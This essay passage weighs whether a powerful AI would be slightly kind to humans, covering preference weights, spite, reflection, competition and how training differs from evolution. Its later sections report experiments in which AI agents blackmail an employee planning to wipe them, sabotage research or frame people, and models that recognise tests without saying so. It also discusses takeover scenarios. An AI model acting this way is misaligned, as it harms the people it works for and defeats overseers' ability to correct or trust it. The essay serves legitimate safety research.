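Diversity of preferences spreads the same total weight on kindness over many more minds. When *q* is a trillionth and every mind has one preference, one mind in a trillion is wholly kind. When every mind has a trillion preferences, 63% of minds are slightly kind, but most of them have only one or two trillionths of their weight on kindness.

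This is good for a weaker species only if a trillionth of the mind's resources is enough to keep it alive. If survival takes a billionth, a mind with a trillion equal preferences needs a thousand kind ones, which practically never happens when the expected number is one. The species would have better odds with a mind that has a billion equal preferences, because one kind preference would then be enough, but the chance that such a mind has one is still only one in a thousand.

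Real preferences also differ in weight. Suppose a mind has a trillion preferences, and the second most important has half the weight of the first, the third has a third of the weight of the first, and so on. A preference in the middle of the list then has only about one 14-trillionth of the total weight.

### How many preferences are independent

Christiano specified that a mind gets more chances at kindness the less its preferences are correlated. Someone who loves Bach's cello suites probably likes his violin partitas too, so counting these as two preferences exaggerates the number of chances. If a mind's trillion preferences all come from a thousand independent sources, it has only a thousand chances. Correlation therefore makes kindness rarer, but it also gives kindness more weight where it occurs, because each source produces a billion preferences and a kind source would account for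 a thousandth of the total.

One person probably couldn't have a trillion independent preferences. The human genome contains about six billion bits of information, which isn't enough to specify them all. Someone who picked them up from experience and lived to 80 would have to form about 400 every second. A civilization could reach a trillion much more easily, because eight billion people would need only 125 each. Christiano had in mind differences between people as well as within them. But a population of identical copies has no more independent preferences than one of its members.

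The small number of preferences in one person suggests that *q* isn't tiny for minds like ours, though it might also seem to hurt Christiano's argument. If people have at most a few million independent preferences and most people are slightly kind, they can't have become kind by having a trillion preferences that each had a tiny chance of being kind.

### What a tiny preference buys

A mind may have a kind preference and never spend anything on it. As we saw, a mind that gets the same value from each extra unit of resources puts everything into its most rewarding aim, while a mind with logarithmic returns gives each aim a share equal to its weight. These are two points on a longer scale. Let *γ* measure how fast returns diminish, so that an extra unit spent on an aim is worth 1/2^*γ* as much after spending on that aim has doubled. If helping has weight *w* and everything else has weight 1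 − *w*, the share *h* that goes to helping satisfies

*h*/(1 − *h*) = (*w*/(1 − *w*))^(1/*γ*)

For a very small *w*, *h* is approximately *w*^(1/*γ*).

| How satisfaction grows with spending | *γ* | Share for a preference with a weight of a trillionth |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to spending | 0 | Nothing |
| With the square root of spending | 1/2 | One part in 10^24 |
| With the logarithm of spending | 1 | One trillionth |
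| Toward a ceiling, with the shortfall halving whenever spending doubles | 2 | One millionth |

A preference with a tiny weight can therefore get far more or far less than its proportional share. Most people get diminishing returns from everyday goods, but we can't assume that every mind will.

A mind might also work like a committee. In John Nash's standard model of bargaining, each member gets nothing unless they all agree. If each member wants only resources and has bargaining power proportional to its weight, they divide the resources in proportion to their weights. A kind member might do even better by trading its claims on distant galaxies for the one planet it cares about, since the others have no special attachment to that planet. But if the committee decides everything by majority vote, a member with a trillionth of the votes may get nothing.

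Sparing a species may take a one-time use of resources rather than a continuing share of them. The notes on AI takeover from Redwood Research estimate that keeping humans physically alive would probably use well under a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually reach, and that keeping them only as digital copies might use a trillionth. A commenter on the notes imagines an AI that loses one unit of value for every living person it kills and gains 1,000 units from every star it uses. Killing eight billion people would lose it eight billion units, so it would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid killing them, even though the value it gets from stars is proportional to the number it uses. It still wouldn't give people stars of their own.

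Eight million stars are few compared with a billionth of the reachable universe, which could be a whole galaxy with a hundred billion stars. If sparing humans required that much, this AI would kill them. "Caring a little" can therefore mean being willing to give up a fixed amount or a fixed fraction. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the notes, means an AI that would still give up a billionth of its resources after learning how vast they were. He thinks this is a natural way to care a little, since even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. One critic replied that this kind of caring fits humans and committees better than a typical AI trained to maximize a reward.

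Small preferences sometimes also fail through ordinary neglect. Redwood Research's notes point out that people and organizations hardly ever do a good job on tiny priorities that take few resources and are unrelated to their other work. You might happily give a dollar to repaint a bench in a town you once visited, but you will almost certainly never get around to it. An AI in the middle of a huge industrial expansion might be better at acting on such preferences, or it might neglect them too.

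Diverse preferences may also make a mind greedier. If an AI's utility function has a hundred pieces, Yudkowsky expects that at least one of them can always be satisfied a little better with more energy, which is reason enough for the AI to enclose the whole sun. If each piece had an independent 5% chance of being insatiable, the chance that at least one was would be 99.4%. But an insatiable preference can still have diminishing returns. A mind with logarithmic returns, for example, always wants more energy but gives each of its aims a share. So an AI that wants all the sunlight might still use some of it to satisfy a kind preference.

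### Rival uses and edited humans

A mind with a kind preference can also prefer something similar more strongly, just as Soares would rather teach the fish friendship than satisfy them. Suppose a mind could leave a weaker species the things it needs or use them in nine other ways, and is equally likely to prefer any of the ten options. It then spares the species one time in ten, which reduces the chance of a good outcome by a factor of ten. Reducing that chance by a factor of a million would take about a million equally attractive alternatives.

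Rival uses for Earth are easy to think of. An AI might want to restore Earth's forests, make the planet more beautiful or fill it with more law-abiding inhabitants. Not every rival use would kill us, though. Greenblatt points out that an AI could destroy the planet for some other purpose and still keep humans alive with relatively few resources.

Preferences can also distort each other, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the supplement to If Anyone Builds It. In their example, an AI whose drives only resemble curiosity and a love of nature might preserve a version of humanity that it had altered to suit itself.

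Diverse preferences make this kind of distortion more likely. Suppose a mind has a trillion preferences and only one in a billion concerns the people it might spare. It then has a thousand preferences about those people, of which perhaps one is kind. The treatment that best satisfies all thousand could differ greatly from what those people want.

But the mind could satisfy many of its other preferences without changing any existing human. If it wants there to be taller humans, it can make some. Kindness in the narrow sense concerns the beings who already exist, so the mind can't satisfy it with replacements. The mind could therefore compromise by leaving existing humans as they are and having the new ones live somewhere else. This wouldn't work if it wanted the existing humans themselves to be taller.

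### Slight spite

A mind with enough preferences to include some kindness by chance also has enough to include some cruelty. A commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don’t come free* asked why an AI that gave a trillionth of its weight to protecting weak agents wouldn't also give a trillionth to watching its enemies suffer, or to exercising arbitrary power over others. The commenter thought they might, for purely selfish reasons, rather be killed than find out what these desires added up to.

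Suppose a mind has a trillion preferences, and each has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being kind and the same chance of being spiteful. The possible results are

- kindness without spite: 23%
- spite without kindness: 23%
- both: 40%
- neither: 14%

The chance of some kindness is still 63%, but the chance of kindness without spite is only 23%. A mind with both might keep people alive out of kindness and torment them out of spite, which could be worse for them than indifference.

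Christiano had set spite aside in his original argument. In reply, he found it quite plausible that an AI's wishes about humans would conflict with our own, but he thought training would favor spite much less than evolution had.

Evolution produces spite less readily than kindness. Hamilton's rule, *rb* > *c*, also applies to harmful acts. If an act hurts its target, *b* is negative, so selection can favor an act that also harms the actor only if *r* is negative too, meaning that the target is less closely related to the actor than the average member of the population is. This greatly limits the opportunities for pure spite. Evolution can still favor revenge and cruelty that benefit the actor by frightening rivals, and people do sometimes enjoy seeing their enemies suffer. But people usually direct such feelings at someone they fear or resent. A powerless species that had never harmed a mind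 would be an unlikely target, though humans have been cruel to powerless beings too.

Greenblatt considers active hostility unlikely. In Redwood Research's notes, he gives an 8% chance that an AI in power would kill large numbers of people because it wanted to, or do things to them that amount to killing them, and a 4% chance that this would cause extinction. One of his reasons is that after reflection, an AI would probably endorse something less specific than a wish about the people now alive. The same reflection could also remove kindness toward those people.

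### Money pumps

A mind with incoherent preferences may have to give some of them up. For example, a powerful mind that controls a valley with a few weak inhabitants might prefer leaving the valley alone to building an observatory there, building an observatory to building a factory, and building a factory to leaving the valley alone.

Suppose it is planning a factory. A trader offers to change the plan to an observatory for one coin, and the mind accepts because it prefers observatories to factories. It pays a second coin to leave the valley alone and a third to go back to the factory. It now has the plan it started with and three fewer coins. This is called a money pump, and the trader can repeat it until the mind runs out of coins.

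Money pumps are the best-known coherence argument, an argument that an agent with inconsistent preferences will make choices that leave it worse off for no gain. Many people conclude that an intelligent agent would notice such losses and change its preferences until they formed a consistent ranking. Under further assumptions about how it handles risk, it would then act as if it were maximizing expected utility.

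The argument doesn't determine what the new ranking would be. The mind could escape this money pump by reversing any one of its three preferences:

- If it comes to prefer leaving the valley alone to building a factory, its first choice is to leave the valley alone.
- If it comes to prefer the observatory to leaving the valley alone, its first choice is the observatory, and leaving the valley alone comes last.
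- If it comes to prefer the factory to the observatory, its first choice is the factory.

The trader can't profit from any of these rankings, but only one of them puts sparing the inhabitants first. The lost coins don't show which preference was the mistake, because the mind thought each swap was worth the coin. The mind could also keep all three preferences and avoid the losses by planning ahead or refusing to buy back any plan it had already paid to abandon.

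The AI researcher Rohin Shah argues in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that "maximizing expected utility" rules out very little. Any pattern of behavior maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to each action that fits the pattern, given everything that has happened so far, and 0 to every other action. This is true of a robot that only twitches and an agent that always chooses the action whose name begins with "A", and it would also be true of a mind that spared every tenth village.

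The theory rules out more if an agent cares only about what the world looks like at a given moment, and not about how it got that way. But Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI's preferences would be limited like this. Coherence arguments allow both kinds of mind, and the difference matters a lot for kindness. A mind that cares only about the final arrangement of matter has no special reason to keep existing people if it could replace them with others it likes better, but one that cares about history can object to the killing itself.

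A coherent mind can also have any number of small preferences. Its utility function could have a trillion terms, including one for kindness. So coherence arguments don't show whether kindness will survive as a mind becomes more consistent.

Incoherence is dangerous for the weak because killing is irreversible. Suppose a mind's moods shift, and on each of 100 occasions it has a 99% chance of sparing a weaker species. The species has only a 37% chance of surviving all 100. A mind that sometimes acts kindly may therefore offer the weak little protection unless it can commit itself to the kind choice.

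### Whether kindness survives reflection

In his replies to Christiano, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called it plausible but still unlikely that an AI with roughly human abilities would be kind. He mainly doubted that any such kindness would last once the AI became far more powerful and thought hard about what it wanted.

Habryka thinks concepts that work well in ordinary life no longer have a clear meaning under such pressure. We care about having a continuous stream of consciousness, for example, but it isn't clear what that would mean for people who could copy themselves and edit their memories. He expects something similar to happen to "respecting the preferences of existing weak agents". "Agent", "existing", "weak" and "preferences" might all turn out to be confused ideas. He doesn't really know what it means for a rat to want something, and an AI might have the same trouble with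 humans.

The new concept of kindness might not favor the beings who actually exist. Habryka thought it more likely than not that he would end up caring about all the minds that could exist, with no special concern for those alive in 2022. An AI might care about an idealized human that it found much more deserving than any real one. Habryka speculated that for a language model, this idealized human could be a thought process optimized for producing internet text.

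Christiano took this to mean that humans who thought for long enough would want to destroy existing agents and replace them with something better. He pointed out that this was a claim about humans, not specifically about AI systems or aliens, and he didn't believe it. He thought humans wouldn't collectively "stamp out 99% of their kindness" given time to reflect, and that most people would be skeptical of anyone who said they would. He associated the idea with utilitarianism, because few people other than utilitarians are impartial between existing creatures and ones not yet created.

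Even if reflection removed 99% of a mind's kindness, the loss might not matter for the small amounts in dispute. A mind that began by devoting a millionth of its resources to the weak would still devote a hundred-millionth, which is ten thousand times a trillionth. To make a difference, reflection would have to remove kindness almost completely or turn it into something else.

Habryka worried that kindness could turn into something else. He compared Christiano to someone from a premodern society who hears about the future and finds it strange that people will do nothing for the gods in the sky or the spirits that make plants grow. We stopped caring about the gods because we stopped believing they existed, not because we weighed their interests and decided against them, and it didn't feel harsh.

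But the comparison works best if weak agents turn out not to exist in the relevant sense. People gave up on sky gods because they found better explanations of the weather. A superintelligence would presumably still find that humans avoid death and object to being killed, whatever it thought of the word "preference". It might decide that these facts don't matter, but then it would be changing its values, not just correcting a false belief.

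Greenblatt also found Habryka's prediction implausible. He could imagine deciding, after reflection, to let copies of himself end because the resources for running them would be better used for something else. But this was partly because he already accepted that they could be ended in such a case. He expected to keep alive people who didn't want to stop existing, and thought that many or most humans and aliens would do the same without needing anything in return. He also expected many of them to make trades or binding promises before they had finished reflecting. He thought this was probably unwise, but it would let preferences they would abandon on reflection still affect the future.

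Habryka replied that Greenblatt was still relying on a conventional idea of preferences. Greenblatt would naturally approve of wherever his own reflection led, but he might not approve of where an AI's led, or even another human's. Habryka thought that a fairly wide range of conditions might produce something like care for other beings, but that there are a great many ways to care, and an AI that cared in a way we didn't endorse would do us no good.

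The AI researcher Richard Ngo gave a more general reason to expect kindness to last. He argued that agents won't change themselves in a way that they can foresee would have horrifying results, so an AI that starts with anything close to kindness will try to steer its own development toward something recognizably kind. Another commenter added that a concern for the weak could influence how the mind revises its concepts, and that this concern needn't push the mind to extremes, since nice people don't try to be as nice as possible.

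In the same thread, Habryka answered that he expected an AI's reflection to horrify him, though not the AI, because the AI would start from different assumptions and have different ideas about how to reflect. He had seen this happen among people. Some members of the effective altruism movement had reasoned their way to hedonic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter in themselves. Habryka found their reasoning deeply horrifying, but they evidently did not.

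Ngo's argument is strongest when the mind can see a change coming and kindness has enough influence to stop it. If kindness has only a trillionth of the weight among the mind's preferences, it may have very little influence on how the mind reflects. A series of small, reasonable revisions could also lead to values the mind would have rejected at the start. Soares had the same worry about people who agree to each step of an AI's help. But the rest of the mind may have no reason to remove such a small preference. In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares say they mostly wouldn't expect a preference for free people getting what they want to survive once an AI began to reflect and modify itself.

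A mind doesn't have to resolve every conflict among its values or organize them into a system. Carlsmith questions the need to do so in moral philosophy, which often looks for general principles to explain and correct our particular intuitions. If you believe in an objective moral truth, you can say the principles bring you closer to it. But if you think you are free to do whatever you want, why not stop when the principles lead somewhere uncomfortable? A mind that liked the people around it and felt uneasy about replacing them could treat the unease as a reason to stop.

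How well reflection goes may also depend on whether the weak can object to how they are treated. In a later discussion of the exchange, one commenter argued that modern ideas of how to care for people come from thousands of years of complaints about bad care, and that it was essential that people receiving care could often push back. The commenter thought a medieval person with unlimited power would probably have made their loved ones miserable. An AI might reflect on what humans want without humans being able to correct it. Christiano's typical helper avoids this problem by asking the people they want to help, but this works only if the helper keeps listening to them.

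In another discussion, a commenter imagined a planet of conscious beings whose conventional morality says that the best future is to build a superintelligent paperclip maximizer and let it turn them all into paperclips, including their children. The beings would strongly object if we stopped them. The commenter predicted that many humans would demand violent intervention anyway, and concluded that we don't respect existing agents in a way that is safe for weaker agents. But many of those people would be trying to save the children, which doesn't suggest that they lack kindness. A kind mind may have to choose among the beings it is trying to respect.

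### Whether competition would remove kindness

A mind could keep its kindness through reflection and still be outcompeted by minds that lack it. One participant in the later discussion expected a large population of AI systems that build further AI systems. The systems best at seizing resources, and at building successors that were good at the same things, would become more common. After many generations, competition could gradually eliminate any slight concern for humans. The participant thought such concern would affect the outcome only if some early AI systems had it and the systems learned to coordinate before many generations of selection. A single AI far enough ahead of all its rivals would also avoid this selection pressure.

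Greenblatt doubted that selection would work against slight kindness. An AI that cares about its long-term power can do whatever it must to stay competitive and act on its other values later. A kind AI and an unkind one might then behave identically until the competition was over. AIs may also find it much easier than people have to pass on their values unchanged.

We can estimate how quickly competition would remove a small preference. Suppose one group of AI systems spends a share *c* of its growth on helping the weak, while a rival group spends nothing on it. By the time the rival has doubled in size *G* times, the kind group's size relative to the rival has shrunk to

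2^(−*cG*)

of what it was. It takes only about 177 doublings to go from one kilogram to all the ordinary matter in the observable universe. If *c* is a trillionth, the kind group falls behind by about one part in eight billion over the whole of that growth. Even if *c* is a thousandth, it falls behind by only about 12%.

A delay at the start could be much more damaging. The month or so that Christiano thought an AI might lose by sparing humans hardly matters if it has no rivals. But if its rivals double in size every month, an AI that waits a month ends up half their size. The same act of kindness can take less than a billionth of an AI's eventual resources when it is alone and half of them when rivals are growing that fast. If the rivals double every year instead, the AI ends up about 6% smaller than they are.

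An impatient AI also loses more by waiting. If it values everything 1% less for each month of delay, waiting a month loses it 1% of the total value, and a preference with a weight of a billionth can't make up for that. But Redwood Research points out in its notes that most kinds of impatience make a takeover less likely, because a very impatient AI has less to gain from one and more reason to accept a deal with humans.

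A race could also make it harder to keep people alive. Greenblatt imagines AI systems producing so much energy that they boil the oceans, so that humans can survive only in huge shelters. An AI willing to devote only a billionth of its resources to humans might not be able to build them. He is fairly optimistic that AI systems would learn to coordinate before that happened. He estimates that slight motives to keep humans alive would fail about 20% of the time because of impatience, uncoordinated competition or mistakes. He thinks there is an 85% chance that an AI has such a motive at all, including motives that come from trade, so the chance that slight motives exist and are enough is about 70%.

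However, one commenter suggested that coordination could eliminate kindness rather than protect it, because AI systems that made agreements and merged their goals might deliberately remove leftover preferences that would have survived in a disorganized population. Even without generations of selection, an AI might choose to drop its scruples if it decided that only winning mattered. A lazy AI could also lose its kindness by accident. Yudkowsky points out that the laziest thing for a lazy person to do might be to build genies that aren't lazy. A mildly kind AI could similarly leave its work to a successor that wasn't kind.

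Even if kindness survives, the weaker species may not stay as it is. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* assumes that a superintelligence has a moderate chance of being somewhat nice and that AI development goes fairly smoothly, but that nobody halts or controls it worldwide. It guesses that most biological humans would still die, or die out, roughly 10 to 80 years later. Some might have their minds copied into computers without their clear consent, and others might have to give up their humanity much faster than they would like.

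## What an evolved example says about trained AI systems

Soares and Christiano were arguing about AI systems, which engineers train and which don't evolve. Even if you accept that the human example raises the chance from 3.6% to 50% that an evolved intelligent species is at least slightly kind, you still have to decide how much of that increase applies to them.

We can reuse the earlier calculation for two groups of minds that may be unrelated. If *t* is the probability that kindness is as common among trained minds as among evolved ones, the chance that a trained mind is kind is

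0.5*t* + 0.036(1 − *t*)

This is about 4% if *t* is 0.01, 13% if it is 0.2, and 27% if it is 0.5. Two people who agree about every evolved species can therefore disagree widely about AI, and much of the disagreement seems to be over *t*. In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares consider kindness much more likely in an alien society than in an AI grown only to solve artificial problems and predict human text. Christiano saw no good argument for expecting humans to be far kinder than trained systems.

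In this model, the estimate always lies between 3.6% and 50%. The fact that AI systems are different from us isn't enough to justify an estimate near zero, which would require a reason to think that training prevents kindness. An estimate above 50% would require a reason to think that training produces kindness more reliably than evolution does.

One possible reason is that an AI might copy humans. This is different from sharing the rate of evolved species in general, because we already know that humans are at least slightly kind. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI inherits our preferences closely enough to inherit our kindness, a 20% chance that it shares the evolved rate, and a 70% chance that neither is true. The estimate is then

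0.1 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% + 0.7 × 3.6% ≈ 23%

### How training differs from evolution

Developers usually train a language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, in several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of mostly human writing. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of how they want it to respond. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives scores, and becomes more likely to do whatever scored well. All of these stages usually rely on gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly in the direction that improves its results.

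Yudkowsky and Soares think this leaves out the shortcut that gave us empathy, in which our ancestors used their own brains to simulate other people's. An AI has neither toes nor nerves, so it can't work out that stubbing a toe hurts by imagining stubbing its own. It has to learn about people from scratch, as things unlike itself. In their comparison, someone who had seen only biological arms might expect a robot arm to need soft skin and something like blood, but a metal arm with an electric motor works without either.

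Some features of biological arms are accidents of how evolution builds things, but others, such as elbows, solve a problem that any arm has, and robot arms have them too. The analogy with robot arms doesn't show which kind of feature kindness is. Unlike our ancestors, a language model also learns from the words of billions of people who describe what hurts them and comfort each other. This is a reason to raise *t*, but not to set it close to 1, because such training could teach the model to produce sympathetic words without giving it any sympathy.

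AI systems also have no relatives to protect or tribe to belong to. Christiano replied that developers select them for doing things people like and for appearing kind. He thought the *a priori* case that this would lead to kindness was about as good as the case that our ancestors' evolution would. If anything, he thought humans had stronger incentives to be unkind. He could imagine AI systems having the same conversation and ridiculing the idea that evolved life could turn out kind.

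Kindness may need culture as well as biology. Christiano considered the argument that human kindness comes mainly from moral norms that built up over many generations, and that AI systems will have no such history. He replied that this kindness extends to beings that took no part in the culture, such as cows. That addresses the worry that a culture's kindness would stop at its own members. It doesn't show that an AI would develop such norms, though language models do learn from the written record of human norms.

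Evolution and gradient descent also differ in how precisely they can shape a mind. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, founders of the AI company Mechanize, argue that Yudkowsky and Soares rely too much on the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns during its life. An adult brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between its cells, more than 10,000 for every bit in the genome. Gradient descent adjusts a neural network's connections directly. Barnett and his co-founders think this makes it more like learning within one brain than like evolution, and so makes its results easier to predict.

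For example, they say that a person who grows up in a culture that condemns lending at interest will very likely come to condemn it too. The person would probably say it is wrong. But the medieval Church condemned such lending for centuries, and many Christian merchants still charged interest disguised as a currency exchange fee. Upbringing may shape people's stated values more reliably than it shapes what they do when money is at stake. Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the idea of simply raising an AI like a child, because culture affects us through our particular brains, and a different species would have reacted differently to the same events.

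More precise control lets developers strengthen kindness if they can recognize and reward it, but it also lets training remove kindness that lowers the score.

### Whether kindness needs its own reward

Steven Byrnes, who researches AI that would learn as brains do, doesn't think an AI would become kind just from having other agents around during training. In the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, he argued that kindness for its own sake has to come from the reward function, the rule that scores the AI's performance. Learning an accurate picture of the world isn't enough. For example, we learn to use pocket calculators skillfully and repair them without coming to feel deeply connected to them.

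Byrnes also said that AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and other board games, wouldn't learn kindness even if it trained against players other than copies of itself. Another commenter objected that in Go one player can win only if the other loses, so a player gains nothing by being nice. The commenter proposed a game in which one player tries to win at Go and the other only wants black stones to form a smiley face somewhere on the board. The first player might then learn to win while letting the smiley face appear.

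Byrnes answered that it would learn to predict the other player's moves, but would have no reason to accommodate the other player's wishes unless that player could take revenge. He compared this to a craft brewer, who takes good care of yeast and gives it plenty of sugar, but does so to make beer. So agents can treat each other well for a long time without being kind in the narrow sense.

Byrnes did see one way a brain-like AI might become kind without anyone planning it. Developers could use a search resembling animal evolution to find its reward function. He doubted they would, because such a search takes a great deal of computation and programmers already write effective reward functions themselves.

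Byrnes's argument is a good reason for a low *t* for systems like AlphaZero, whose reward depends only on winning. It applies less clearly to language models, which learn much of what they do by imitation, and he said he had no opinion about them. Developers of language models also reward considerate behavior directly. But a score can depend only on what the developers can observe, so it can reward considerate behavior whether or not the AI cares about anyone.

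Yudkowsky expects such rewards to produce something other than kindness once circumstances change. Evolution favored people who sought sugar, fat and sex, and now that we have more options, we eat ice cream and use condoms. An AI that learned to please people might similarly pursue something that went along with pleasing them in training. Christiano found this inconsistent because, by Yudkowsky's own account, similar and apparently weaker pressures made our ancestors kind, and humans stayed kind in a world very unlike the one they evolved in.

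Sexual desire evolved because it led to reproduction. Contraception can break that link, but people still want sex, and they still love their children. So a trained motive can survive a change of circumstances even when it no longer achieves what the training was for. That is encouraging if an AI's motive is something like concern for people, but not if it is a liking for high ratings.

### Training that continues after the system is smart

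Christiano found one argument for a low *t* compelling. Evolution had little time to replace kindness with calculation once our ancestors became smart, but AI developers keep training their systems as the systems become smart.

Christiano thought the argument worked only if kindness is a disadvantage on the tasks the AI trains on. He agreed that an AI would eventually stop being kind if it trained for long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious liability. Even a small disadvantage would add up over training. Suppose an AI can do a task in a considerate way or a ruthless way, and the ruthless way scores slightly better, so that each round of training multiplies the odds of the considerate way by 0.99. An AI that starts out considerate 99% of the time will be considerate only half the time after about 460 rounds, and 1% of the time after about 910.

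Very slight kindness is much harder to train away. To detect a difference in average score between two ways of behaving, you need roughly

(random variation in score ÷ difference in average score)²

attempts. If kindness lowers the average score by a millionth of the random variation, that is about a trillion attempts. If it lowers the score by a trillionth, it is about 10^24. As with natural selection, pressure this weak can hardly remove a motive, although it can't create one either.

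Training also directly shapes only how an AI behaves in the situations it trains on. No AI has practiced deciding what to do with a weaker species that it could safely destroy. How an AI would behave in that position depends on how it generalizes from ordinary tasks, such as fixing software and answering emails. If it is rewarded on those tasks for ignoring anyone who is in the way and can't complain, it may learn to ignore them in general.

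Researchers have begun to measure these pressures. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for working out why a trait becomes more common during reinforcement learning and which training features are responsible. If researchers could apply this framework to concern for people who can't affect an AI's score, they could test Christiano's condition directly.

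### Language models as a second example

Today's chatbots are usually considerate, but they aren't a second example independent of humans, because they learned from human writing. If they are kind, they may have copied it from us, so their kindness would be weak evidence of how often minds become kind on their own.

We could still learn a lot about AI from the evolved example. To predict whether the next AI system will be kind, we don't need to know whether kindness would have arisen without human help. If copying works, the chance that AI inherits our preferences is higher than the 10% in the example above.

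In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". He finds it a close call between what Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus would want on reflection and what a median human would want, but thinks he would probably pick Claude. He remains very worried about future models. This is one person's judgment of a model his employer made, but if it is even roughly right, kindness in trained minds can't be as rare as squiggles.

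Barnett and his co-founders argue that even the bad behavior of current models looks human. In the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of evidence that AI systems have alien drives, including models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks, flattered users and praised Hitler. Barnett and his co-founders reply that people do all of these things, so the cases fit human drives better than alien ones. They add that such behavior is rare, and that models seldom do anything like plotting to kill everyone, even though millions of people use them every day in situations that were never in the training data.

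Human drives would be almost enough to give an AI the small amount of kindness in dispute. Even people who blackmail and cheat usually devote a millionth of their preferences to the weak. But human drives wouldn't make a powerful AI safe in general. One reader of the essay pointed out that a human who became superintelligent would also be very dangerous, because they would probably have selfish preferences that the rest of us don't share.

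The essay's main objection is that the theory of alien drives can't be tested. Yudkowsky and Soares say that friendly behavior is weak evidence about a model's motives because developers trained it until it behaved that way. Barnett and his co-founders reply that you could dismiss anyone's behavior this way. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office could be plotting to poison everyone, but without specific evidence of a plot, you should assume the coworker is being generous.

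The best reply came from a commenter who argued that some risks follow from the structure of a situation and wouldn't show up in weak systems. Humans had many children until they became capable enough to separate sex from reproduction. Someone who studied only our less capable ancestors would have seen no sign of the change. The commenter also complained that when researchers produce dangerous behavior in an experiment, people dismiss the setup as artificial, even though the experiment was only meant to show that the behavior is plausible.

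This reply is a reason not to be very reassured by friendly models, but it doesn't show that they are secretly indifferent to us. If weak models would be friendly whether or not powerful ones will be kind, their friendliness shouldn't change our beliefs about powerful ones much in either direction. The cookie example also leaves out that we trust coworkers partly because we know a great deal about humans, including how rarely they poison each other. We would know less about a coworker whose manager had spent months rewarding him for seeming generous.

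### Teaching a model to behave well

Humans evolved kindness without anyone intending it, while AI developers deliberately try to make their systems considerate. Christiano therefore thought it was beside the point to say that nobody knows how to solve alignment, because humans became kind without anyone solving it. Developers' efforts should help if training can give a model the intended values as well as the intended behavior.

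Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested how far such training carries over to new situations. They used fictional scenarios in which an AI agent can reach its goal by doing something unethical. In one, the AI reads emails showing that an employee is about to wipe it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In the others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

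Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, misbehaved an average of 22% of the time across the three scenarios. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

They got the same improvement from a dataset one twenty-eighth the size, in which the AI only advised users on their ethical dilemmas and never faced temptation itself. The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. Claude normally rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left out that step, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

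In another experiment, the researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AI characters. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on tasks meant to make the model less harmful.

These results support a higher *t*, or at least a higher chance of copying, because good behavior spread well beyond the examples. But the experiments also show that good behavior can be narrow. Training on situations like the test improved the test scores without reducing misbehavior in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more in one of the scenarios when the researchers gave the AI a name other than Claude. The researchers think the model had partly left the character they trained and reverted to what it learned in pretraining, including science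 fiction about dangerous AI. If a model's kindness belongs to a character, it may disappear when the model stops playing that character.

Training on the same examples can also produce different values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models first on documents discussing how they should behave, and then on examples of good behavior. Two models trained on identical examples could come to hold different values because they had read different documents. Developers can use this to steer a model, but it also means they can't tell what a model values just from the behavior they rewarded.

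Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that documents about badly behaved AI made a model less aligned in situations close to those in the documents, but that the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. On more realistic tests, models scored about the same whether their documents described well-behaved or badly behaved AI. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, and Kutasov and his co-authors warn that their methods may not work the same way elsewhere.

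Anthropic has since sounded more cautious. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This fits the earlier experiments, which also found that the most obvious kind of training generalized badly. By contrast, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on new tests and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and outperformed methods from 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. However, the study covered only failures that people already knew how to measure.

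Poor generalization matters a great deal for kindness. People would most need an AI to be kind if it became powerful enough to ignore them, and that situation would be unlike anything in its training.

### From kind behavior to kind preferences

A model might also behave well because it knows it is being tested. According to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about studying what happens inside AI systems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recognized that it was being tested when it scored 0% on Anthropic's tests of misbehavior, a result that made alignment look solved. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. They used it on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was being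 tested but didn't say so.

A test result is informative only if a kind AI and an unkind one would behave differently. Suppose a kind AI passes a test 99% of the time, and an AI that only wants to look good passes 98% of the time. Passing then multiplies the odds that the AI is kind by only about 1.01. Running more tests of the same sort wouldn't help much, because an AI that can see through one of them can probably see through the others.

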